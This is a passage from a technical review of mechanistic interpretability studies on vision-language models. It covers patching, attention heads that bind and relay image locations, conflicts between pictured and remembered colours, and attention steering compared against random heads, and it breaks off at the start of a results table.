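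So these heads were necessary but not sufficient, while the binding heads in Qwen3-VL-8B were sufficient but mostly unnecessary. Much of this contrast arises because the two papers define "sufficient" differently. Gandikota and colleagues left the rest of the target run intact. Stöhr and colleagues replaced each of the other heads' outputs with one average for all image tokens and one for all text tokens, which removes the differences between words. The model can then hardly process the question, so it isn't surprising that it couldn't answer with only a dozen heads intact.

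Each picture in their pairs serves as both source and target, so a head's average recovery is also the average damage from replacing its output with the one from the wrong picture. Ranking heads by recovery therefore favours necessary heads, whose loss would make the model's answers worse.

### What the choice of pair leaves out

Patching can detect only information that differs between the two runs. In the knife example, both runs have the same question, so a head that passes on the word "top" produces the same output in both, and copying that output changes nothing. The head's recovery would be 0 even if the model could not answer without it. Patching with Stöhr and colleagues' pairs also misses heads that read the question. Changing the question as well as the picture, as Gandikota and colleagues did, makes these heads detectable, but only if each change should lead to a different answer.

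Even with a good pair, a patch can fail because it is in the wrong place. When Gandikota and colleagues changed the wording to "Look at the star. What letter is written in it?", copying the binding heads' outputs at the shape word moved the pointer in only about half of cases. Copying their outputs at the following words as well raised this to 87%, because the heads were doing the same job at more tokens.

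Synthetic tasks are also narrow. Gandikota and colleagues removed the letters Q, O, I, L and J from their task because the model often misread them, and the heads that read letters were partly specific to that task. When each panel contained a three-letter word for the model to write out, giving these heads the source's image values produced the source's word in only 1.4% of cases, and just its first letter in another 15.8%. The binding and relay heads transferred much better to the word task, which fits the idea that they pass on a location regardless of what is there.

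It is less certain that other models work the same way. Gandikota and colleagues did not search for heads in other families of models, but they copied the running vector at the colon in five of them. This moved the pointer in 65.5–84% of cases in three of these models, but in only 30.5% in Gemma-3-12B and 38.5% in Idefics3-8B. A model that had lost track of the panel would give the same result 25% of the time by chance. In Gemma-3-12B and Idefics3-8B, the pointer may be spread over several tokens.

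### Tests on photographs

To see whether the heads depend on plain panels, Gandikota and colleagues drew the four shapes and letters on top of ordinary photographs and reused the heads they had already found. Copying the binding heads' outputs gave the predicted letter in 96.7% of cases, and copying the relay heads' values did so in 98.3%. Both figures are higher than on plain panels. A busy background evidently doesn't prevent these heads from working, but the shapes still have a white fill and a black outline, so they are much easier to find than a knife on a cluttered table.

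They also used unaltered photographs with natural questions, such as "What animals are in this image?" For these, they blocked attention within one run, rather than copying activity between pictures, and recorded where heads attended. If the comma after the first animal could not attend to that animal's name, the model named the same animal or object again in 79.6% of lists. Blocking the comma's attention to the colon instead left 98.0% of answers unchanged. So with photographs too, the model uses what it has already written to keep track of its progress.

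The evidence about binding heads on these photographs is weaker. At the end of an object's written name, they attended more to that object than to the next one in 85.5% of lists, but random heads from the same layers did so in 69.4%, so much of the effect isn't specific to binding heads. The result is also only a correlation, and doesn't show that the model uses their output to locate objects in ordinary photographs.

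Stöhr and colleagues also copied head outputs between real photographs, staged with two objects against a uniform background. The heads with high recovery were the same as in the synthetic pictures. In Ministral, averaging 6–9 heads removed most of the effect on photographs, about the same as for flat shapes. InternVL required 10–27 heads on photographs and 10–14 on flat shapes, so the computation may be spread across more heads when the objects are real.

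### Values that don't fit the new run

A patched run mixes activity from two runs in a way that the model would never produce by itself. For example, sixteen heads might indicate panel 3 while the rest of the model still has information pointing to panel 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a copied value may be incompatible with its new context. It recommends combining patching with ablation, held-out examples and patches of unrelated states.

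General damage probably doesn't explain the binding heads' results, though. A damaged model might answer with any letter or none, but in 86% of cases the model gave the letter that can be predicted only by combining the source's location with the target's picture.

Failed patches are harder to interpret, because a patch can fail even when the heads it targets are able to redirect the model. In the list task, Gandikota and colleagues copied queries that pointed the reading heads at a particular panel. If the model had not yet used that panel, it answered from there in 88.2% of cases. If it had already written that panel's letter, it did so in only 0.6%. When the researchers also stopped the comma from attending to the letter already written, the model answered from the chosen panel in 97.6% of these cases.

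## When the picture contradicts what the model has learned

When a model is asked the colour of a strawberry in a photo and the strawberry is red, both the picture and the language prior favour the answer "red". The score for "red" therefore doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether the model read the colour from the picture at all.

With a photo of a blue strawberry, the picture supports "blue" and memory (what the model learned in training) supports "red". The natural measure is the logit difference, the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "red", which is positive when the picture's answer is ahead and negative when memory's answer is ahead. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as the question asking for a colour, cancels out. Because each head adds its output to the running vector, researchers can estimate how much each head raises or lowers the difference.

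### Blue strawberries

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, made a dataset of such pictures that later studies of these conflicts also use. They took pictures of 575 objects with a well-known colour and changed the hue but not the texture or shading. They then asked three models with about 7 billion parameters either about the object in the picture or about such objects in general:

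| Question | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on recoloured pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "What color is this strawberry?" | 82–87% | 82–84% |
| "What color are most strawberries?" | 84–87% | 38–47% |

The models often answered from the picture rather than from memory, even when the question was about strawberries in general. With the altered animals, by contrast, models gave the usual number of legs whatever the picture showed. A likely reason is that colours are easy to see and legs are hard to count. When the models got "this strawberry" questions wrong, they usually confused similar shades such as gold and orange, so even these errors mostly didn't come from memory.

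### Heads that favour the picture and heads that favour memory

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B that are involved when a picture contradicts what the model has learned. They used strange pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had the models complete a sentence like "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across about 430 pictures, the learned answer was still more probable than the pictured one in 27% of cases for LLaVA and 24% for Gemma.

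Ortu and colleagues scored each head by applying the model's output layer directly to the head's output at the last token. This method, the logit lens, shows which words the output favours by itself. They chose the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the memory answer and the 20 that most consistently favoured the picture answer. Most of these 40 heads were in the last layers. In LLaVA, the picture-favouring heads put 61% of their attention on the image, compared with 29% for the memory-favouring heads and 22% for the average head. Scoring whole layers the same way suggested that attention mostly supports the picture answer, while feed-forward blocks mostly support the memory answer.

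They then changed the heads' attention weights at the last token, using a strength $\lambda$ between −3 and 3:

$$A_{\text{image}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{image}} \ \text{ (picture-favouring heads)}, \qquad A_{\text{text}} \leftarrow (1+\lambda)\,A_{\text{text}} \ \text{ (memory-favouring heads)}$$

With positive values of $\lambda$, the share of cases in which the memory answer came out ahead rose to 74% in LLaVA and 83% in Gemma. With negative values, LLaVA's share fell to 16%. The same change in 100 random heads made little difference.

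These heads clearly affect the balance, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. At $\lambda = 1$, the picture-favouring heads pass on nothing from the image. Above 1, their image weights become negative, which never happens in a normal run. At $\lambda = 3$, a head that had been adding evidence for "sun" subtracts twice as much. Ortu and colleagues also report that, at this strength, the memory answer's average rank among all possible next tokens in LLaVA worsened from 3 to 31. So although the memory answer beat the picture answer in 74% of cases, the model would often have written something else. Since the intervention changes both groups of heads at once, it also can't show how much each group matters.

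Ortu and colleagues also tested whether the picture-favouring heads attend to the evidence that contradicts memory, by zeroing the image tokens these heads attended to most. In LLaVA, removing 10–30% of the patches this way sharply increased the share of memory answers, which eventually levelled off at about 80%. Removing the same number of random patches had little effect.

In 20 pictures where the object that contradicted what the model had learned was outlined, the picture-favouring heads gave patches on that object about twice as much attention as the background in LLaVA and 4.4 times as much in Gemma. Random heads gave both about the same. This is good evidence that the picture-favouring heads' attention maps show where the unusual feature is, but weaker evidence that the model gets its answer through those heads, because zeroing a patch hides it from every other head too.

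### Changing only the instruction

Lietzow and colleagues kept the recoloured picture the same and changed the question from "What color is this strawberry here?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?" They tested five models and, for each one, used only the pictures for which it answered both questions correctly. This left between 73 and 212 of the 467 pictures, depending on the model.

They copied activity at the last token from one run to the other, in both directions. Most heads had almost no effect, but between 8 and 24 in each model clearly moved the answer towards that of the source run. Copying one such head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed 27–74% of answers, but copying in the opposite direction changed at most 2.6%.

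The patches show that a memory answer is easy to disrupt by replacing a single head's output. They do not support Lietzow and colleagues' description of these heads as sufficient to restore memory answers. The test of that claim is to copy from the "usually" run into the "here" run, and this almost never changed the answer.

Zeroing all of these heads together gave a clearer result. The last column gives the effect of zeroing the feed-forward blocks that the same method picked out:

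| Model | Heads zeroed | Memory answers that switched to the picture's colour | Picture answers that switched to the usual colour | Memory answers that switched with feed-forward blocks zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% | 11.3% |

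They conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. They report no comparison with random heads, but general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the result, because it would probably have harmed both kinds of answer and wouldn't reliably produce the colour in the picture.

The heads also worked differently in different models. In Qwen and LLaVA, they put about 19–24 percentage points more of their attention on the image for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, their attention hardly changed, although zeroing them had an even larger effect. Comparing PaliGemma's attention maps for the two questions would have shown almost no sign of the heads' role.

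To check that the heads weren't specific to colours, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with 42 strange scenes from the same collection as the wolf. They found nearly all the same heads. Zeroing the heads found in this search switched 38–59% of memory answers and 4–14% of picture answers. With only 17–33 usable scenes per model, the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

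### Whether the model registered the colour

When a model answers that a blue banana is yellow, it may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it and still given the colour it learned for bananas. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tests which explanation is right in ten models, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 recoloured pictures and the question "What color is the banana?"

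The study applied the logit lens to the last token after every layer. The answer matching the picture typically took a stable lead 36–71% of the way through the network. After the last layer, it was ahead in 58% of cases for InternVL2-8B and in up to 96% for the best models.

To check whether the colour was missing when a model answered from memory, the study measured how much the model's internal vectors differed between the ordinary and the recoloured picture. The difference was about as large as when the model answered from the picture, with a ratio between 0.81 and 1.20 in every model. Simple classifiers trained on the vectors could also detect the recolouring from early layers on, with an AUROC of at least 0.86, and their confidence was nearly the same for both kinds of answer.

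This makes it unlikely that the models failed to detect the change, but the study's method of counting failures has a problem. InternVL2-8B gave the picture's answer the higher logit in only 58% of cases, yet the same paper reports 83.6% accuracy for its written answers on a subset of the pictures. The model may begin its answers with a word like "The", which would make the scores for "blue" and "yellow" at that point weak evidence of the colour it goes on to name. Many of the supposed failures may then have been correct answers, and it would not be surprising that they looked the same as the successes inside the model.

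The study also reports that the final logit gap between the two answers predicts success across models, with a correlation of 0.85. This is nearly true by definition, because the study counts a success whenever the gap is positive.

To test causation, the study copied internal vectors from a run on the ordinary picture into a run on the recoloured one, at a layer around where the picture's colour overtakes the usual one as the model's answer. Copying the vectors of all tokens changed 60–84% of answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. Copying only the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models. Copying only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, and copying only the last token changed at most 1%.

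These patches show that the image tokens still determine the colour in the answer at that depth. They don't show that memory overrides the picture, because the ordinary picture contains a yellow banana. A model with no memory of bananas would also switch from "blue" to "yellow" if it took the colour from the copied image tokens.

### Why the results differ

In all three studies, the balance between picture and memory shifts from about the middle of the network onwards. Ortu and colleagues place the important heads later than the others do, possibly because they used the logit lens, which detects heads that write the answer directly. Lietzow and colleagues found that only a few late heads do this. Most of the heads they identified had strong effects without favouring either colour word, so the logit lens would miss them.

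The largest disagreement is about whether patching the last token works in vision-language models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* concludes that it doesn't, yet Lietzow and colleagues changed most answers that way. The depth of the patch probably explains much of the difference. If a researcher replaces the last token's vector too early, later heads can still collect the colour from the image tokens. When Lietzow and colleagues copied last-token vectors between the ordinary and the recoloured picture, most of the effect came in a window that began 52–76% of the way through the network. In the experiments with letters in panels, copying the last token also changed almost no answers up to layer 20 of 36, but nearly all of them from layer 30.

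How to interpret a patch's effect also depends on what differs between the two runs. Lietzow and colleagues found that patches from the "here" run took effect 3 to 19 layers earlier than patches from the "usually" run, which they saw as a sign that visual information arrives first. Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens and found the reverse order, with the memory answer rising first and the picture answer overtaking it later. Both findings could be right, because the two runs in Lietzow and colleagues' experiment share a picture. An early patch may therefore carry only the request to report what the picture shows, and later layers would then extract the colour from the picture.

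Differences in instructions may also explain which heads each study found. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked models to report one or the other. They found "router heads" that promote the answer from whichever source the model was asked to report. Some of the heads in Lietzow and colleagues' experiment may do the same, responding to "usually" more than to any conflict between blue and red. Ortu and colleagues gave no such instruction, so their picture-favouring heads may be involved in a different part of the process.

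The choice of model can't explain all of these differences, because all three studies include a version of LLaVA-NeXT. But the choice does affect the details, as PaliGemma shows. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives another example, using prompts that overstate how many objects are in the picture. Disabling a few heads reduced the resulting errors by at least 40% in three models, but the heads copied from the prompt in different ways in each model.

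Ortu and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues both conclude that attention heads matter more than feed-forward blocks. But both intervened only at the last token, and feed-forward blocks may act at other tokens. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower, either naming it or showing a picture of it. Most models gave the answer learned in training, rather than the one in the false statement, more often when given a picture. For questions about who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 52% of cases with a picture and 4% with a name.

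When Paraselli and colleagues disabled feed-forward blocks at the picture's tokens, five layers at a time, the models shifted strongly towards the answer in the text. The picture in this experiment only identifies the tower and doesn't contradict memory, so the result may not apply to pictures that do, such as those of blue strawberries. Still, it shows that feed-forward blocks at the picture's tokens, where the other two studies didn't intervene, can be a major source of answers from memory.

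### From conflicts to ordinary pictures

Heads that favour the picture in a conflict are not necessarily the ones that attend to it when there is no conflict. They may still be active on ordinary pictures even if removing them has no effect there.

Suppose some heads add 3.0 to the logit of the colour in the picture, while memory adds 2.0 to the logit of the usual colour:

| Picture | Lead of the model's answer with the heads | Result without the heads |
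|---|---|---|
| Blue strawberry | "blue" leads "red" by 1.0 | "red" leads by 2.0 |
| Red strawberry | "red" leads "blue" by 5.0 | "red" still leads by 2.0 |

The heads do the same thing in both cases, but removing them changes the answer only for the blue strawberry. A test that counted only changed answers would wrongly suggest that the heads act only when the picture contradicts what the model has learned.

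Ortu and colleagues tested their picture-favouring heads on 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. These questions avoid the problem with the red strawberry because the models couldn't answer them from memory, and accuracy without the image was 50%. When they set the heads' attention to the image to zero at the last token, accuracy stayed at 87% for LLaVA and 84% for Gemma. They conclude that the models use these heads selectively when picture and memory conflict, not for visual processing in general.

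The first part is reasonable, since changing a head that all visual questions depended on should have affected these. The second part is too strong. The heads stood out because their outputs favoured words like "sun", and such a head may contribute little to a "yes" or "no", with or without a conflict. The intervention was also milder than the strongest ones in the main experiment, which made the image weights negative and also boosted the memory-favouring heads. There could also have been a loss too small to show up in accuracy, or other heads may have made up for it.

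A fairer test would ask the same type of question about objects for which the model has no usual answer to remember. For colour, a researcher could ask about a mug or a car and measure how much the logit difference between the right colour and another one falls when the heads are disabled. For position, a researcher could use the design in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which pairs ordinary photos with their mirror images and keeps questions whose answer changes between "left" and "right". Most objects have no usual side, so a head that switches the answer between the two photos must carry information about the picture.

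### One head on both routes

A head passes on whatever it attends to, so a head labelled "picture-favouring" or "memory-favouring" may not always favour the same source. If the question is about "this strawberry here", a head could attend to the strawberry's patches and pass on "blue", but if the question is about strawberries in general, the same head could attend to the word "strawberry" and pass on something that leads to "red". The shift in attention in Qwen and LLaVA fits this description, though it doesn't prove it.

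Ortu and colleagues' scores also show that the labels hold only on average. Their memory-favouring heads favoured the picture answer in about 15% of examples, and their picture-favouring heads favoured the memory answer about as often. Many of the heads changed when they repeated the search on recoloured objects. Of the 20 picture-favouring heads, 13 in LLaVA and 14 in Gemma were the same as before, but only 10 of the 20 memory-favouring heads were. These overlaps are still far larger than expected by chance, which would give fewer than one head.

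Lietzow and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In a second search, they kept the question fixed and changed the picture, which should find heads that carry the colour. Of the heads that stood out in this search, 61% had also stood out when only the question changed. Zeroing the heads that moved the answer towards the source run's had these effects:

| Model | Picture answers that switched | Memory answers that switched |
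|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32.1% | 3.8% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 17.4% | 35.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 1.8% | 25.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues emphasise that picture answers were still more robust here than memory answers had been in the main experiment. But within both Qwen and LLaVA, picture answers now depended more on the heads than memory answers did, reversing the earlier pattern. So whether a study finds heads for using the picture or heads for recalling what the model has learned depends partly on what it changes between runs. In PaliGemma 3B, one set of heads mattered for both kinds of answer. This could be because some heads serve both routes, or because different heads within the set are responsible for each.

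Research on text-only models has already gone through a similar change of view. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes separate "memory heads" and "context heads" in GPT-2 XL, where the conflict is between what the model learned and what is in the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that such roles can reverse. They picked four heads in Gemma-2B whose removal made the model rely more on the prompt when a single sentence contradicted its memory. When a coherent paragraph contradicted its memory, removing two of the four made the model rely less on the prompt.

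The effect of combining interventions was also unpredictable. In the paragraph case, the best single intervention raised the probability of the memory answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and the best three raised it to 0.24, but the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that a head's role depends on its input from earlier layers, which other interventions change.

Lietzow and colleagues propose combining both kinds of picture with both kinds of question to isolate heads that respond to the conflict itself. A head would qualify if its effect in the conflict case were larger than the sum of the separate effects of the picture and the question. This might not be enough, because a head that passes on the picture's colour only when the question contains "here" would also meet this criterion, even though it responds to the instruction rather than the conflict and would do the same for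 a red strawberry.

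## Forcing heads to look elsewhere, and the comparison with random heads

Ortu and colleagues turned heads' attention to the whole image up or down. Steering is more specific because a researcher picks one part of the image and forces chosen heads to attend there. If someone asks what happens in a comic strip and the model describes whichever panel the researcher picked, those heads can evidently change the answer.

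### A bias on the attention scores

Steering changes the scores that a head computes before the softmax. If $z_{ij}$ is the score between tokens $i$ and $j$, the new score is

$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = \begin{cases} z_{ij} + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is in the chosen region} \\ z_{ij} - \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is elsewhere in the image} \\ z_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is a text token} \end{cases}$$

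The bias $\beta$ sets the strength. Adding $\beta$ multiplies a token's share by $e^{\beta}$ before the softmax rescales the row. Here is an invented head that a researcher steers towards panel 2:

| Bias | Weight on text | Weight on panel 1 | Weight on panel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0% | 99.98% |

The two main studies of steering both use a bias of 10,000. At that strength, the head gives all its attention to the chosen region, including what it normally gives to text. Gandikota and Bau describe attention to text as untouched because they add no bias there, but the softmax still removes it. Even a head that normally ignores the image gives all its attention to the chosen region.

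A steered head may therefore be doing something it never does in a normal run. If later layers can use what it passes on, the answer may change even though the model usually answers without that head, as with the binding heads in Qwen3-VL-32B. Successful steering shows that heads can change the answer, but a researcher has to disable them to find out whether the model normally relies on them.

### Steering the gaze heads

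Gandikota and Bau steered the 100 gaze heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, the heads whose attention best follows the panel named in the question. An example on their project page asks for the main action in "this particular comic panel" of a strip about a cat, without saying which panel. Without steering, the model described the first panel, where the cat discovers a treasure map. When they steered the heads to panel 3, it answered "Cat explores underwater", and for panel 6, "Cat explores space".

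For the main test, they used 500 strips of six panels and steered to each panel in turn, which gave 3,000 cases. The question was always "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?" Another model, Claude Sonnet, then picked the panel that best matched the answer. A random pick would match the steered panel 16.7% of the time.

| Heads steered | Answers that matched the chosen panel |
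|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with the most image attention for their layer | 69.0% |
| 100 heads selected mainly for concentrated image attention | 60.2% |
| 100 random heads from layers 20–35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Steering all heads made the model write nonsense, possibly because the bias stopped every head from reading the question and the words the model had already written. The same problem may explain why accuracy fell to 73.0% with 200 heads. With only five heads, accuracy was 36%. Gandikota and Bau report the best result across these numbers of heads, 83.1%, which may be slightly too high because they chose it using the same strips.

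They could also change the target while the model was writing. When they switched the target panel every 50 tokens, the model described the current target in 71% of the segments, compared with 16% when they steered random heads. On ordinary photographs, they steered the heads to the box around an object and asked "What is the main object in this part of the image?" The model named that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random heads, so the effect isn't limited to comics.

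The random heads' scores in the table may be too low. Gandikota and Bau count an answer as a miss if it is nearly identical to the unsteered one, so an intervention that does nothing scores 0%, even though an answer that always described the same panel would match the target in one case out of six. This rule could have lowered the random heads' score by up to 16.7 points, which is far too little to explain the gap.

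A bigger concern is that the result depends on where the random heads come from. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from all heads with a gaze score below the median, random heads redirected 38.6% of answers. In InternVL3.5-8B, 50 random heads redirected 40.7% of answers and 50 gaze heads redirected 36.0%. With 100 or more heads of each kind, the gaze heads redirected more. Random heads can evidently steer a model too, and testing a single set reveals little about how well they usually do it.

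### Twelve ways to find heads

Kadir and Sonntag tested this directly in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, which appeared in October 2026, four months after the gaze-head paper. They also used Qwen3-VL-8B and ranked heads by their average attention to a target region, but they varied three choices in the ranking:

- The question names a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or an object ("Find the truck.").
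- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question or from the answer as the model writes it.
- The strips consist of comic panels or photographs.

This gives 12 combinations, and they took the top 100 heads from each. Gandikota and Bau's own method is the combination of position, last token and comics.

Two rankings from different halves of the same data shared 96–99 of their top 100 heads. Switching between comics and photographs left a median of 84 heads the same, changing the type of question left 55, and measuring attention from a different token left 49. So about half of the heads that seem to attend to the right place depend on the choice of token.

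To test steering, Kadir and Sonntag put four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave the model four lettered answers, one for each photograph. They measured the probability of a letter $c$ while steering a set of heads $S$ to the photograph for that letter, then while steering it to the photograph for another letter $d$:

$$\text{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid S \to c) - P(c \mid S \to d)\big]$$

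CERS stands for Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering. If the probability of "A" is 0.7 when the heads are steered to A's photograph and 0.3 when they are steered to another, the score is 0.4. If the model tends to answer "A" for other reasons, it will do so in both runs, and the subtraction cancels out that tendency. A negative score means that steering the heads to a photograph makes the model less likely to choose it.

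Their necessity test uses a single photograph and asks which of four things it shows. They block the heads from attending to the image, by subtracting 10,000 from the scores, and measure the drop in the probability of the right answer. They then subtract the drop for an unrelated photograph that shows none of the four options:

$$\text{NCS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c) - P(c \mid S \text{ blocked})\big]_{\text{right photo}} - \mathbb{E}\big[P(c) - P(c \mid S \text{ blocked})\big]_{\text{unrelated photo}}$$

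For one set of heads, blocking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 with the right photograph, a drop of 0.112. With an unrelated photograph, the probability rose from 0.217 to 0.230, which counts as a drop of −0.013. The Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) is therefore 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

The comparison with an unrelated photograph is meant to cancel out general damage, but it can't do this well. The model is already close to guessing when it sees the unrelated photograph, so damage can't lower its performance much further.

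### Random heads steer equally well

For each of the 12 sets, Kadir and Sonntag drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads in every layer, leaving out the heads in the original set. These are the scores of the 12 sets:

| Question, and where the attention comes from | Steering score: comics | Steering score: photos | Necessity score: comics | Necessity score: photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
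| Position, last token | −0.003 | 0.159 | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position, question's words | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Position, answer's words | 0.033 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Object, last token | −0.303 | −0.132 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Object, question's words | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| Object, answer's words | 0.078 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

For each of the 12 sets, at least two of its 20 random sets steered as well or better. Random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could have reached almost any conclusion. For example, the set that scored 0.148 would look much better than a random set at −0.34 and much worse than one at +0.84, but its score was almost the same as the average of its 20 random sets, 0.147.

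Kadir and Sonntag could not explain why some random sets steer so much better than others. The 20 random sets for one combination come from the same layers, yet their scores differed by up to 1.1. The amount of attention the heads normally give to the image explained only 3% of the variation. This makes some sense, because a bias of 10,000 overrides a head's normal attention.

### Heads that the model needs

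The necessity scores gave a much clearer result. The two sets of heads chosen using object questions and attention at the question's words scored 0.116 and 0.126. Kadir and Sonntag compared each with 250 random sets, which averaged 0.002 and −0.001, and no random set scored as high. The two sets chosen in the same way using position questions also scored higher than all of their 20 random sets, but none of the four sets chosen from attention at the last token did.

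They then blocked one of the object-question sets at only some tokens. The score was 0.140 when they blocked it at the question and the answer options, and 0.000 when they blocked it at the last token. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that in LLaVA, image information reaches the answer mostly through the question tokens. It also suggests why ranking heads by attention from the last token misses the heads the model depends on.

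Heads that select a region have nothing to select in a single photograph, so Kadir and Sonntag made a second, more demanding test with 120 grids of four photographs, in which only one of the four answers was right. They hid either the right photograph or another one from the heads and compared the probability of the right answer in the two cases. Greying out the photograph completely made a difference of 0.716, the most that blocking could achieve. The eight sets from the question's or answer's words reached 0.18–0.38, and the four last-token sets reached at most 0.007.

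Last-token heads do matter in some other models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the set from object questions had a small necessity score, 0.024, but all 20 random sets scored lower. In Qwen3.5-9B, the set from position questions scored 0.223 on a collection of other benchmarks, compared with 0.060 for a single random set.

### How far the two papers disagree

| | Gandikota and Bau | Kadir and Sonntag |
|---|---|---|
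| Picture | Six comic panels in a row | Four photographs in a grid |
| Model's task | Describe the main action | Choose one of four letters |
| Measurement | An AI judge matches the text to a panel | Probability of a letter |
| Random comparison for the main result | One set of 100 heads from layers 20–35 | 20 sets with the same number of heads per layer |
| Result for the gaze heads | 83.1%, against 14.6% for random heads | −0.003, against an average of −0.039 for random heads |

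Kadir and Sonntag did not repeat the comic-strip test with many random sets, so they have not refuted the 83.1% result. The 68-point gap is also large. Gandikota and Bau varied the number of heads and the strength of the bias, and their random heads from layers 20–35 stayed between about 4% and 16%, so another draw from those layers would probably not have reached 83%.

Kadir and Sonntag do undermine the more general claim that these heads control which part of an image the model uses. On their task, the gaze heads were no better than random heads at steering the model, and the model didn't need them. They also show that comparing a set of heads with only one random set is not enough to establish that the set is special.

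The same heads may have given such different results because the tasks differ. The model needs only a panel's content to describe it, but to choose a letter it must also match that content to one of the options in the text, and strong steering stops the heads from attending to text. The change from a row to a grid could also matter, because Gandikota and Bau identified their heads with panels arranged in a row. Neither paper tests these explanations separately.

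Letter probabilities are also a stricter measure. Kadir and Sonntag object that the judge in Gandikota and Bau's released code always has to pick a panel. The instructions in the gaze-head paper let the judge reject incoherent answers, but it would still assign a vague answer that fits several panels to one of them. This could add some noise, though the judge applied the same rules to gaze heads and random heads.

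Weaker steering may be more specific. In a small pilot on four of the 12 sets, Kadir and Sonntag varied the bias from 1 to 10,000. At a bias of 3, the two object-question sets scored 0.869 and 0.789, far above all five random sets drawn for each. The gaze heads scored 0.308, also above all five of their random sets, while the equivalent set from photographs scored 0.027 and did not stand out from its random sets. At a bias of 10, the scores of the two object-question sets had fallen to 0.317 and 0.396.

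The invented head at the start of this section lost the last of its attention to text in this range, between biases of 3 and 10. Loss of attention to text could therefore be why strong steering no longer distinguishes the selected heads, though the pilot doesn't test this.

Five random sets per comparison is also very few. If the four sets were independent and no better than random, three or more of them would beat all five random sets about 1.6% of the time. But the two object-question sets share 85 of their 100 heads, and Kadir and Sonntag tried seven strengths, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. The pilot is still worth repeating with many more random sets.

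Another way to avoid extreme attention is to leave it alone and amplify what a head already outputs. Stöhr and colleagues did this for the heads they had found by patching left and right, above and below, and front and behind:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\langle h-\mu,\, v\rangle\, v$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output and $v$ is a direction of length 1 that separates, for example, "left" from "right" in training examples. If the output is 2 units from $\mu$ along $v$, towards "left", and the strength $\alpha$ is 0.5, the change increases this distance to 3 units. A head that carries no information about position has little to amplify, so successful amplification is better evidence about the head's normal role than the effect of forcing its attention.

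Steering at most 1% of the language model's heads this way raised accuracy on such questions by 1.4 percentage points in InternVL3.5, 6.5 in Ministral3 and 7.9 in Gemma3. Steering random heads did not reproduce these gains, and its effect varied widely between runs.

Gandikota and Bau do not seem to have published a direct reply to Kadir and Sonntag. The closest is the November 2026 paper in which Gandikota and colleagues chose heads by patching instead of by attention. Most of the heads they found for reading letters were also gaze heads, which supports the idea that many gaze heads pass on what is in a panel. But the model usually answered correctly with these heads blocked from the image, which is consistent with Kadir and Sonntag's view that such heads are often not necessary.

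### Visual retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) found some of the largest effects of disabling a few heads. They gave models a photograph and a description of an object in it, and asked for the coordinates of a box around the object. They ranked heads by how much attention the output tokens gave to the correct region, called the top ones "visual retrieval heads", and set the outputs of the top 20 to zero. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

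In Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on a standard set of such descriptions fell from 91.3% to 20.4%. Disabling 20 random heads left it at 91.1%. Across all eleven models, accuracy fell from 69–94% to 5–32%, while disabling random heads lowered it by at most 8 points.

The heads also mattered for ordinary questions. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B with the same 20 heads disabled:

| Benchmark | Intact model | 20 random heads disabled | 20 retrieval heads disabled |
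|---|---|---|---|
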